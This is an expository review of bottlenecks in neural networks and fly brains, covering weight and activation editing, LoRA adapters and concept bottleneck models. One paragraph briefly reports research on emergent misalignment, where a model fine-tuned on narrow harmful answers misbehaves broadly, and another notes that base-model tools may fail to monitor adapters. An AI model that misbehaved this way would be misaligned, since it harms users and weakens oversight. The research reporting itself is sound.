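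Skip connections add another difficulty. During training, the decoder always receives middle values and skip values computed from the same noisy image. An edit can change the middle values to ones typical of a smiling face while the skip values still encode a closed mouth. The decoder then receives a combination that did not occur in training, although each set of values did.

The small grid probably helps because each position covers a wide area of the image. In the face model that Kwon and colleagues edited, one position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 color values. If edits to this layer are easier to predict, this wide coverage seems a likelier explanation than a small number of dimensions.

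### Switching on a fly's neurons

In the fruit fly, experimenters can edit a natural bottleneck a few neurons at a time. The brain sends commands to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, through descending neurons whose fibers run through the neck. Earlier estimates of their number ranged from 250 to 550 pairs, and the usual figure was about 300. In a complete wiring map of one fly, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, counted 1,316 descending neurons, or about 650 pairs, connecting a brain of about 140,000 neurons to a cord of about 20,000.

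In *Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control in Drosophila*, Cande, Namiki and colleagues (2018) tested about 160 descending neurons. They used 130 genetic lines of flies in which chosen neurons make a light-sensitive channel, so that red light excites them. Six flies from each line received 30 pulses of light lasting 15 seconds each, while six genetically identical flies went without a nutrient that the channel needs. Software mapped the flies' behavior from video without human labels, and the researchers looked for regions of the map that the flies visited more often when the light came on.

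Cande and colleagues found at least one such region for 119 of the 130 lines, and exactly one for 86 of them. Exciting the neurons DNg07 and DNg08 together made flies groom their heads, and exciting DNg25 made them briefly run fast. These results are surprisingly orderly for such a crude edit. But the researchers did not run the same screen on neurons deeper in the brain, so the results don't show that the neck is a better place to intervene.

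The effects also depended on what the fly was already doing. In the line for a neuron called DNb01, flies that had been moving their wings or abdomen tended to move the front of the body, and grooming flies tended to twitch their front legs slightly. Flies that had been still tended to stay still. Across most lines, a fly's behavior just before the light came on predicted its next behavior better than in the control flies.

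### A hundred behaviors through a narrow layer

Nande, Dubinkina and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior*, tried to explain such findings with a small artificial network. It has 100 inputs, one for each behavior the animal might intend, and 100 outputs representing motor units. A narrower layer between them represents the descending neurons. Only one input is on at a time. In the main comparison, each behavior requires its own set of ten motor units to be on and the other 90 off. Nande and colleagues trained the network with middle layers of different widths and recorded the critical width, the smallest at which it produced 98% of the behaviors correctly.

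With randomly chosen motor units, the critical width was about 35. It fell to 13 when the commands were modular, meaning that the behaviors were divided into five groups of 20 and each group had its own 20 motor units, much as different kinds of grooming might share muscles. Modular commands are simpler to specify. Choosing any ten of 100 units takes about 44 bits, while choosing one of five groups and then ten of its 20 units takes about 20 bits. But letting the groups overlap by only two motor units raised the critical width to 30.

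To imitate the fly experiments, Nande and colleagues forced each middle unit fully on in turn, counted the behaviors whose motor commands stayed the same, and averaged the results across units. About 80% of behaviors were unchanged in the random network at its critical width of 35, compared with about 40% in the modular network at its critical width of 13. The modular network did worse because its middle layer was narrower, so each unit had a larger effect on the output. When the two networks had middle layers of the same width, more behaviors were unchanged in the modular one.

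This complicates the idea that a narrower layer is easier to steer. Narrowing the layer makes each unit's effect easier to see, but each edit also changes more of what a person wanted to leave alone.

Modularity made the effects more coherent. In the random network, forcing one unit on might activate two motor units and turn off three others, with no obvious connection among them. In the modular networks, the affected behaviors tended to belong to the same group, and in one example a single unit altered nearly a whole group. The trained weights had become modular along with the commands, so the coherence came from the structure of the outputs as well as from the narrow layer.

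But that example can't be typical at the critical width. If every unit affected only one group of 20 behaviors, at least 80% of the behaviors would survive. Only about 40% do, so the average unit must disturb behaviors in at least three of the five groups.

### Where the model and the fly part ways

Nande and colleagues also report that, at a fixed width, modularity makes the effect of forcing a unit depend more on the intended behavior. They measure this state dependence by how many bits of information the resulting behavior gives about the intended one. Without any forcing, this is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. They point out that in their model this measure is proportional to the share of behaviors that forcing leaves unchanged. When fewer behaviors change, more of the output still reflects what the animal intended, so this finding restates the robustness result.

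The proportionality holds because forcing a unit in the model never turned several intended behaviors into the same one. In real flies, though, exciting a neuron with light can make flies engaged in various activities all start grooming their heads. The model shows how one unit can disrupt a family of related commands, but it doesn't explain how one or two types of neuron can replace many behaviors with a single recognizable one. It also leaves out feedback and timing, and Nande and colleagues say it is highly unlikely to describe the nerve cord's activity accurately. They add that the causation might be reversed, with modularity as the basic constraint and the bottleneck as an efficient response to it.

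The wiring map also challenges the assumption that the neck, like the model's middle layer, is narrower than the output. Bates and colleagues counted 1,316 descending neurons but only 1,031 effector neurons, which control muscles, hormones and internal organs. The neck is still narrow compared with the brain.

The descending neurons don't fully determine the fly's movements either. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (Cheong, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,328 descending neurons and 5,927 sensory neurons in the nerve cord of another fly. Bates and colleagues estimate that most groups of effector neurons receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. Like skip connections, the sensors in the legs and wings send the output information that bypasses the bottleneck, which is probably one reason the same descending signal can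 have different effects. The signal can also change after it passes the neck. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that other neurons connect to the descending fibers inside the cord, and that exciting one group of eight made the neurons for escape easier to activate.

The idea of modularity has held up better. Bates and colleagues grouped the descending neurons, and the ascending neurons that carry signals back to the brain, by their connections. They matched many of the groups to behaviors such as walking, grooming and feeding. They inferred most of these matches from the wiring, since earlier work had established functions for only about 9% of the neurons.

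### Does one neuron act alone?

If exciting one type of neuron makes a fly walk, that neuron might carry the whole command, or it might activate others that carry the rest. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) excited three small sets of descending neurons while recording from many others. One set makes flies walk forward, another makes them groom their antennae, and the third makes them walk backward. All three activated additional descending neurons. The forward-walking set still did so after the researchers cut the connections to the nerve cord, so connections within the brain are enough to activate the additional neurons.

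Braun and colleagues then removed the flies' heads (a fly can live for hours without one) and excited the severed fibers of the same neurons. The backward-walking neurons still made the flies walk backward. The forward-walking neurons now made the abdomen contract, and the grooming neurons only brought the front legs closer to the neck. In the brain, the forward-walking set connects directly to 32 other descending neurons, the grooming set to 23 and the backward-walking set to 14. The team tested nine more sets and again found that those with many such connections stopped producing their behavior in headless flies, while those with few or none still produced it.

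Removing the head also cuts off every other signal from the brain, so this experiment can't prove that the missing descending neurons caused the loss. The behaviors that survived were also often simpler, such as curling the abdomen. But the recordings, the wiring and the headless flies all point to recruitment for the more complex behaviors. Some neurons control only part of a movement. *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila* (Yang, Brezovec and colleagues, 2024) describes one type that lengthens strides on the outside of a turn and another that weakens strides on the inside.

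Recruitment may explain why such crude stimulation can produce natural behavior. When Braun and colleagues excited the forward-walking neurons, a small group of descending neurons that are silent when a fly starts walking by itself became active, so the nerve cord received an unusual combination of signals. But most of the other recorded neurons behaved much as they do in ordinary walking, so the brain had filled in most of the normal pattern. They also found that descending neurons for similar behaviors mostly excite one another and tend to inhibit those for other behaviors, which would help keep the pattern consistent.

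The code values in an ordinary autoencoder aren't connected to each other. If someone changes one of 32 values, the other 31 stay the same, even if the new combination never occurs in the data. To coordinate the values, the person has to find a direction that moves several of them together.

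## What happens when weights are edited instead of activations?

A weight edit affects every later input, so it is useful for correcting a fault in a general rule, such as when a generator draws every lamp lit. It can also alter pictures unrelated to the one that prompted it. Several experiments suggest that these side effects depend more on how people compute the edit than on which layer they edit.

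### Storing one new pair

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats a layer as a memory. The layer receives a vector k, called the key, and returns v = Wk, called the value. In a network that draws churches, one key might match the tops of towers, and its value would lead later layers to draw a dome there.

To put a tree there instead, a person chooses the key k\* and a new value v\*. The new weights must return v\* for k\* and should disturb the values of all other keys as little as possible, as measured by the total squared error. The solution is

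W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys, so it captures which directions are common among them, and the vector Λ is scaled so that the edit produces the new value. The added matrix has rank one, so for every input the edit adds the same vector Λ to the layer's output, multiplied by a number that depends on the input.

That number determines the side effects. Any other key k receives the following fraction of the change made for k\*:

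(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose a memory holds the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, and someone edits the value for (1, 1). The formula shifts the value for (1, 0) by 20% of the requested change and the value for (0, 1) by 80%. An edit that ignored C would shift each by 50%. If the requested change has length 1, the formula lowers the total squared error from 1.25 to 0.80, because more of the change falls on the rarer key.

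The same calculation suggests that edits affect other inputs more in narrow layers. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.18 for 32 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. If keys were random and equally long, an edit to the weights just after a 32-value bottleneck would typically give any other input about 18% of the requested change, in either direction, compared with under 2% in the wide layer. Real keys are not random, but a narrow layer has fewer dimensions in which to separate them.

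### Spires in place of domes

Bau and colleagues extended the formula to nonlinear layers and tested it on StyleGAN2 generators. In one test, they replaced the domes of generated churches with pointed spires. They compared an edit limited to the formula's direction with two less restricted edits, using 10,000 images. They used a network to measure how many dome pixels had changed correctly, and a metric called LPIPS to measure the visual difference outside the domes, where zero means no difference.

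| Weights that could change | Dome pixels changed correctly | Difference elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, limited direction | 92% | 0.02 |
| One layer, any direction | 81% | 0.29 |
| All layers | 41% | 0.36 |

The first two edits both change only one layer, so the large gap between their side effects comes from the limit on direction. The limit can also make an edit weaker. When the goal was to make faces smile, the limited edit raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%, while the free edit to one layer raised it to 91%.

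A rank-one edit can reverse a relationship between distant objects in an image. When a model generates images of kitchens, bright windows normally come with reflections on the table. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of scenes to find a rank-one change to one layer that made reflections fade when a window appeared. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the method to image classifiers. One edit used a few pictures of cars to make a classifier treat wooden wheels as ordinary wheels, and the researchers tested it on other vehicles with wooden wheels.

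### Lamps go out, walls stay lit

In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes* (2022), Cui, Jahanian and colleagues wanted to switch lamps on and off in photographs. They had too few matching photographs to train on, so they made pairs with a StyleGAN2 generator of bedrooms. Each layer of this generator computes style values, which are weighted sums of the entries of the code w, plus constants. Cui and colleagues marked the lamp pixels in one image, found the style value that influenced those pixels most, and set it to a number they chose. Doing this for every image is equivalent to editing the weights, because the same result comes from setting that value's weights to zero and its constant to the chosen number.

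Raising the value made lamps realistically brighter. Setting it to a negative number often left an unnatural dark patch over the lamp, and the lamp's light on the wall could remain. David Bau, a co-author of the paper, has said in talks that the group found about 20 other units that controlled subtler lighting effects. When Cui and colleagues trained a second network on the darkened images, it also left some reflected light on the ceiling. The network did better when they reversed the pairs and trained it to turn a brightened room back into the original.

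Two lamps in one picture also changed together. To change just one, Cui and colleagues applied the new value only at the grid positions around it. The unit had an obvious meaning, lamplight, but a person who expected it to work like a light switch would have been wrong about the walls and the second lamp.

### The best layer depends on the edit

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) used the rank-one formula to change what an image generator draws for a phrase. They edited Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors that guide the image. After one such edit, "the Prince of Wales" produces an image of Prince William instead of Prince Charles.

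They tried 11 layers, all of the same width, on two sets of requests. One set changed default attributes, such as making roses blue. The other changed who holds a role or what an object looks like. The score combined how often an edit carried over to related prompts with how often it left unrelated prompts alone. Layer 9 scored best on the first set and layer 7 on the second. For edits that gave people an emotion such as anger or surprise, the layers nearest the input worked best.

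The score varied modestly between layers, from 0.76 to 0.82 on the first set and from 0.88 to 0.96 on the second, which had only ten requests at this stage. On the edited prompt itself, the edit succeeded at least 91% of the time at every layer.

The editing method made a more visible difference. In a preliminary comparison, Arad and colleagues trained the same kind of matrix by ordinary fine-tuning to make the Tower of Pisa look like the Eiffel Tower. The model then also drew the Eiffel Tower when the prompt was the Colosseum or the Statue of Liberty. Rank-one edits failed in other ways. Adding glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face, and editing a different layer helped little or not at all.

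### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of finding where a network stores a fact and editing it there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the name in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", which spoils the answer, and then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers. If the probability of "France" recovers, those layers carried the fact.

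They then used ROME, a rank-one editing method, to replace each correct answer with a false one. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, the tracing results should predict how well an edit works. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most layers. Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

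The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks. Average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, and little was left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including one for side effects on similar subjects. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, where the fact's location should matter more. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so.

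Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, sharpened this result by looking for the best possible edit at each location. They tried to make a language model with 7 billion parameters more truthful by editing its attention heads, 1,024 small units that move information between words. They chose the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. When the edit simply added the average difference between true and false answers, these heads did much better than random heads. When the edits were trained to make the model more truthful, 16 random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as adjusting the whole model, although none of the five separated true from false well.

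Location looked important with the simple edit, but most of its advantage disappeared when the edits were optimized. The same error could affect comparisons between a U-Net's bottleneck and its other layers.

### A bottleneck inside the weight change

Wang and Veitch's method relies on an identity that links weight edits to activation edits. Suppose a rank-one edit adds the matrix baᵀ to the weights W. For an input o, the layer then returns

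(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)b

The edit adds the direction b to the activations, as a slider would, but with a strength of a·o, which varies with the input. What the edit adds depends on the input only through this number.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, widens the passage from one number to r numbers. It is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only the change

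ΔW = BA

where A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B expands them to the size of its output. A matrix that maps 4,096 values to 4,096 values has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, and one of rank 1 has 8,192.

An adapter has its own encoder, code and decoder, but it runs alongside the original matrix, which still passes on everything it did before, much like a skip connection. The code therefore fully determines the change the adapter makes at that matrix, but leaves out much of what determines the output.

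*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that the individual numbers in an adapter's code have no fixed meaning, for the same reason as in a linear autoencoder. At rank 1, only the code's scale and sign are arbitrary. The paper argues that the code is still unreadable, because a single direction has to represent everything the adapter learns.

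### Sixty-five thousand customized models

Dravid and colleagues looked for meaningful directions among weights in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024). They generated pictures of about 65,000 artificial people and fine-tuned a separate copy of a diffusion model on each person, using rank-one adapters. Each customized model is represented by a list of about 100,000 adapter weights, and they used principal component analysis to reduce the list to 1,000 coordinates.

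Every artificial person was based on a photograph with labels such as "male" or "narrow eyes". For each label, Dravid and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the coordinates and took the direction n that separated people with the attribute from people without it. The edit is

θ′ = θ + αn

where θ is the list of weights for one person's model and α sets the strength. The new model draws that person with the new attribute in every later picture.

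A face-recognition network measured how well each person's identity survived these edits, compared with adding words to the prompt or using Concept Sliders, which are adapters trained on contrasting descriptions. For narrow eyes, the new edits scored 0.72, against 0.52 for the prompt and 0.53 for the sliders. For gender, the scores were 0.45, 0.39 and 0.33, respectively. People could also combine several edits with little effect on the rest of the scene.

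Another test gives clearer evidence that a small space can help. Training an adapter without constraints on one photograph of a new person gave an identity score of 0.43, because the model overfitted the photograph. Restricting the weights to the space found from the other models raised the score to 0.64, close to the 0.69 that unconstrained training reached with several photographs.

The directions still mix attributes that tend to occur together, such as gender and facial hair, though the mixing decreased as the number of models grew. One step along a direction changes adapters in many layers at once, so it isn't an edit to a bottleneck layer. The weight changes form a small space because all the models do nearly the same job: each draws one particular person.

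### One number per matrix

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, asked whether people could understand the narrowest possible adapters, which have rank one. The team added these adapters throughout Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, and trained them on 1,000 worked solutions from a model that reasons at length. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the original model. On three tests of mathematics and science, they produced 73% to 90% of the improvement that came from training every weight. On one mathematics competition, they raised the score from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full training.

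Each adapter passes one number for each token (a word or part of a word), the narrowest width possible, so together the adapters produce 448 numbers per token. Ward and colleagues had another language model read the passages where each number was largest and judge whether the number had a single clear meaning. It found one for 22% of the numbers, about the same rate as for the model's ordinary neurons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder that expanded the 448 numbers into about 2,000 features, with about 16 active at a time. Of these features, 62% had a single clear meaning.

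Removing the adapters from the model's feed-forward parts badly hurt its scores, so the numbers these adapters produce matter to the output. But attempts to steer the model with them were inconclusive. Ward and colleagues had to scale the numbers to more than 50 times their normal size to see an effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and start over. The researchers also suspect that automatic descriptions often miss what a feature does.

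Rank-one adapters can change a model's behavior in situations unlike their training examples. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* reports that Turner and colleagues linked the onset of this behavior to a rotation of the vector b in a rank-one adapter. The rotation might have served as a warning sign, but Isayama and colleagues later found the same rotation when the training data were harmless.

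Tools built for the base model may also miss what an adapter adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that adapters of every rank it tested produced features only weakly aligned with the base model's, at an angle of about 74 degrees. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model failed to reconstruct the adapter's contribution. Higher-rank adapters activated more features, but these were no closer to the base model's, so lower-rank adapters were no easier to monitor with the base model's tools.

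### At the bottleneck or elsewhere?

None of these studies compares a weight edit at a bottleneck with an equally well-optimized one elsewhere in the same network, and most involve no narrow layer. ROME, for example, succeeds by editing GPT-J at one of its widest points. The matrix it edits takes 16,384 values as input, four times the width of the vectors that pass between the model's blocks.

The results are evidence against the claim that weight edits away from a bottleneck are erratic. Rank-one edits succeeded at nearly every layer of GPT-J and at every layer tested in the CLIP text encoder. Side effects were worst when people let too many weights change too freely, as in the church generator and the Eiffel Tower example.

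The evidence for the other half of the claim, that edits at a bottleneck are intuitive, is indirect. Limiting an edit to a few directions reduced its side effects on images of churches, and keeping the weights in a small space helped recover a face from one photograph. Both methods restricted the change itself but applied it to layers that were not bottlenecks, and edits can be restricted this way at any layer.

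Researchers could test this directly with an autoencoder like Ting's. They would try to make every elongated galaxy rounder, once by editing the weights that read the 32-value code and once by editing the weights that read the 512-value layer after it. They would match the two edits by how much rounder the elongated galaxies became, then measure how much each edit changed the galaxies that were already round. If the keys in each layer were spread out evenly, the edit next to the bottleneck should change those galaxies more.

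## Can a bottleneck be trained to use human concepts?

Designers can train a bottleneck to use human concepts by labeling those concepts in the training data and penalizing the network when the bottleneck's values disagree with the labels. Each value then usually matches its named concept on new examples of the same kind, but it can still carry other information or depend on evidence that has little to do with the concept. People can correct wrong values by hand, which often improves the output, though correcting only some of them can make it worse.

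### Bone spurs and wing colors

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a simple way to train almost any network to use human concepts. They resize one layer to k values, one for each named concept, and train those values to match concept labels. The encoder g turns the input x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and a second part, f, uses these to predict the label y as f(ĉ). The network doesn't widen again after the bottleneck because its output is a single label rather than an image. The code ĉ is complete in the sense that it contains everything f receives about the input.

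Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize, over all training examples i,

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

L_Y is the error in the label, L_C is the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. Independent training instead fits g to predict the true concepts and f to predict the label from those true concepts, then connects the two. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.

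Koh and colleagues tried all three on knee x-rays and bird photographs. The x-ray network uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird network uses 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing color, to pick one of 200 species. The bird photographs come from the CUB dataset, which most later work on these models also uses. The x-ray column gives the root mean squared error.

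| Training | X-ray error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

Using concepts did not make predictions from x-rays less accurate, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Radiologists grade arthritis from these same signs, so the list of concepts leaves out little that matters. Using concepts lowered accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points, but it helped when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time in that test, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models.

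### Correcting a striped chest

A person can correct a concept's value by overwriting it and running f again, which is an activation edit on a named value. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the encoder fails to detect a bird's striped chest, so the model predicts the wrong species. When a user who can see the stripes switches "striped chest" on, the prediction becomes correct.

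The arithmetic behind such a change can be simple. Suppose f gives species A 2 points for a striped chest and 1 for a white throat, and always gives species B 1.5 points. If the encoder detects only the white throat, B wins by 1.5 to 1. Switching on the striped chest raises A's score to 3, so A wins. Anyone who can see the weights can predict this before making the edit, which wasn't possible with the sliders in image generators.

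Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true values from the dataset. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f was trained on true concepts. Corrections also substantially improved the bird models, though it took several to make a large difference, partly because they were made in random order. Koh and colleagues note that their bird results are optimistic, because they assumed that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

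Corrections failed in one joint x-ray model whose λ was only 0.01. Its values matched the concepts less closely, and replacing them with the true ones slightly increased the error. In the joint bird model, f receives unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so someone correcting a concept has to decide which number means "yes". Koh and colleagues used a score near the top of the range seen in training. Giving f probabilities made corrections work better, but raised the error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

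### What else "red wing" can mean

Suppose there are three equally common species. A and B have red wings and C does not. The encoder gives "red wing" a value of 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.05 for C. If values above 0.5 count as "yes", every concept prediction is correct. But f can also distinguish A from B by checking whether the value is above 0.9, although both have red wings. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

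A true yes-or-no answer about the wing would give 0.92 bits of information about the species. The soft value gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so about two-thirds of a bit leaks. A person who reads 0.85 will probably take it for slight doubt about the wing's color, but it actually indicates species B.

Leakage also spoils corrections. In a photograph of B with its wing in shadow, the value might fall to 0.3. If a user sees that the wing is red and correctly sets the value to 1, f wrongly names species A.

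Joint training encourages this leakage. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, values of 0.95 and 0.85 add an average of 0.11 to the concept loss, compared with values of 1. Koh and colleagues gave the concepts a weight of 0.01 in their bird model, so the penalty would be about 0.001. If no other concept separates A from B, telling them apart can lower the label loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69. In sequential training, leaking doesn't lower the encoder's loss, but its values may differ between species anyway, and f can learn to use the difference. In independent training, f learns only from true concepts, so it can't learn to use that difference.

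In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a hummingbird in a picture that several concepts describe. The scores for some of those concepts went up, and two of the four displayed concept predictions became wrong, but the model still named the right species. The visible concepts don't explain this correct answer, though one picture can't show how common such cases are.

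### Where the bird accuracy comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues measured the problem more thoroughly in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026). Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy concept labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. Even a photograph that shows only a bird's head is labeled with the usual tail and legs of its species.

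These shared labels agree with the original annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. An encoder that followed what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% on the shared labels. Published models score around 95%, which they can reach only by recognizing the species and filling in its typical features. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original annotations without any images, and the best one identified 37.5% of the species. A model using only these concepts could exceed that figure, because a single paid worker annotated each photograph and made mistakes, and because images contain gradations that yes-or-no labels omit. But models that supposedly rely on these concepts often exceed 70%.

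To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the image each concept value could depend on, then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the concept values alone. The classifier was right 72% of the time when each value could depend on the whole bird, 43% when it depended on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with a patch of 9 by 9. Accuracy on the concepts also fell, from 96% to 90% and 76%, so some of the drop came from losing legitimate evidence that doesn't fit in a small patch. Even so, most of the species information came from outside the larger patch.

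Small patches also let researchers check where the evidence for each concept came from. With the shared labels, the strongest evidence for head concepts was near the head 80% of the time, but the strongest evidence for body concepts was near the body only 18% of the time. The network was inferring body concepts from the head, which identifies the species well. Training on the original annotations changed these figures to 59% and 46%. So a value named "striped chest" may describe the face, and a person who inspects the chest to correct it would then be checking the wrong part of the bird.

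### Repairs for leakage

Rounding every value to yes or no would stop the leak in the three-species example, but it barely reduces the leak in the bird models. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concept values of a jointly trained model, the share of species that a linear classifier could identify from them fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With 112 concepts, the pattern of yes and no answers is enough to identify many species. If the encoder produced that pattern by recognizing the species, the pattern remains after rounding.

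Another repair for an incomplete list of concepts is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed values z that f receives along with the concepts. The concept values are then less likely to leak, and accuracy usually rises. But the named concepts no longer cover everything f uses. As Koh and colleagues point out, nobody can cleanly change one concept, because z may also contain information about it.

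Concept embedding models give each concept more room. For every input, the encoder computes one vector for the concept being present and another for its being absent, then mixes them according to the probability p that it is present:

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. The two vectors still depend on the image, though, and can carry any information about it. When Saralajew and colleagues trained such a model on the annotations of individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the species. A linear classifier given only the probabilities identified 52.2%, and one given the vectors identified 68.6%. In another test with the shared labels, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's probability by only 0.03 on average but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so someone who monitored only the probabilities would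 have missed most of the effect.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to remove the extra information instead of making room for it. Their training objective is to maximize

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

Each I is a mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. Z is the layer before the concepts, C the concepts, Y the label and X the image. The last term penalizes information about the image in the concept values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, ordinary losses for predicting the concepts and the label replace the first two terms.

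The three-species example suggests a limit to this method. Telling A from B adds two-thirds of a bit to the information about the image, which is penalized, and the same amount to the information about the label, which is rewarded. When β is below 1, the reward for this leak is larger than the penalty, and only the requirement to match the concept labels works against it. The penalty should be better at removing details that don't help identify the species.

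Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage and more reliable corrections. The penalty raised the bird accuracy of a jointly trained model with soft concepts from 70.8% to 72.7%, compared with 91.9% for their network without concepts. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Their claim of consistent improvement is too strong, because several models got slightly worse on a dataset of animals, one falling from 83.6% to 82.3%. Given the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, a gain in bird accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts have become cleaner.

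### True corrections that make things worse

Even without leakage, correcting one value can make the output worse if other errors remain. Suppose a bird has a red wing and a brown tail, but the encoder mixes them up, so the code marks the wing as not red and the tail as red. If f only counts red parts, it still outputs the right answer, one. Correcting only the wing changes the count to two, and correcting only the tail changes it to zero, so the count is wrong until both are corrected.

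Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often correcting concepts does harm in models with a side channel. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the increase in average loss compared with making no corrections. Their bird models used lists of 50 concepts, and they tried 512 random orders of correction for each. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198.

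An existing remedy trains the model to predict well when every concept is correct. Correcting all 50 concepts then lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss still rose above its uncorrected level at least once. Hardly anyone will check all 50 concepts, so users are likely to stop partway.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty on any increase in loss when one more concept i is corrected:

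max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small even before this repair, so the 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds. But these are averages over many birds, and individual predictions could have changed more.

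The harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what determines the species. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, had argued earlier that leakage is harmless if the side channel holds everything the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues proved that a correction can still raise the loss by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The harm comes from how f responds to combinations of concepts and side-channel values that it never received in training, and the conditions only restrict where information is stored. Image generators with skip connections have the same weakness when someone edits only the middle layer.

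A different approach lets one correction change related concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes stochastic concept bottleneck models, which use a multivariate normal distribution to capture how concepts vary together. If red wings and red tails rarely occurred on the same bird, correcting the wing color to red could also make "red tail" less likely.

### Generators with named sliders

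Image generators can have a concept layer too. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut a trained generator in two and inserted a small autoencoder between the halves. The autoencoder's code has scores for named attributes, such as smiling, and 40 unnamed values. They trained only the autoencoder. It learns to pass the generator's internal values through unchanged, so that the picture stays the same, and to match the concept labels an existing classifier assigns to the generated images.

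This would make the code readable but wouldn't guarantee that people could use it to control the output, so the training also includes edits. It swaps the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling", decodes the result and penalizes the autoencoder if the classifier doesn't detect the requested change. The unnamed values stay fixed during the swap, which makes them less likely to store the named concepts.

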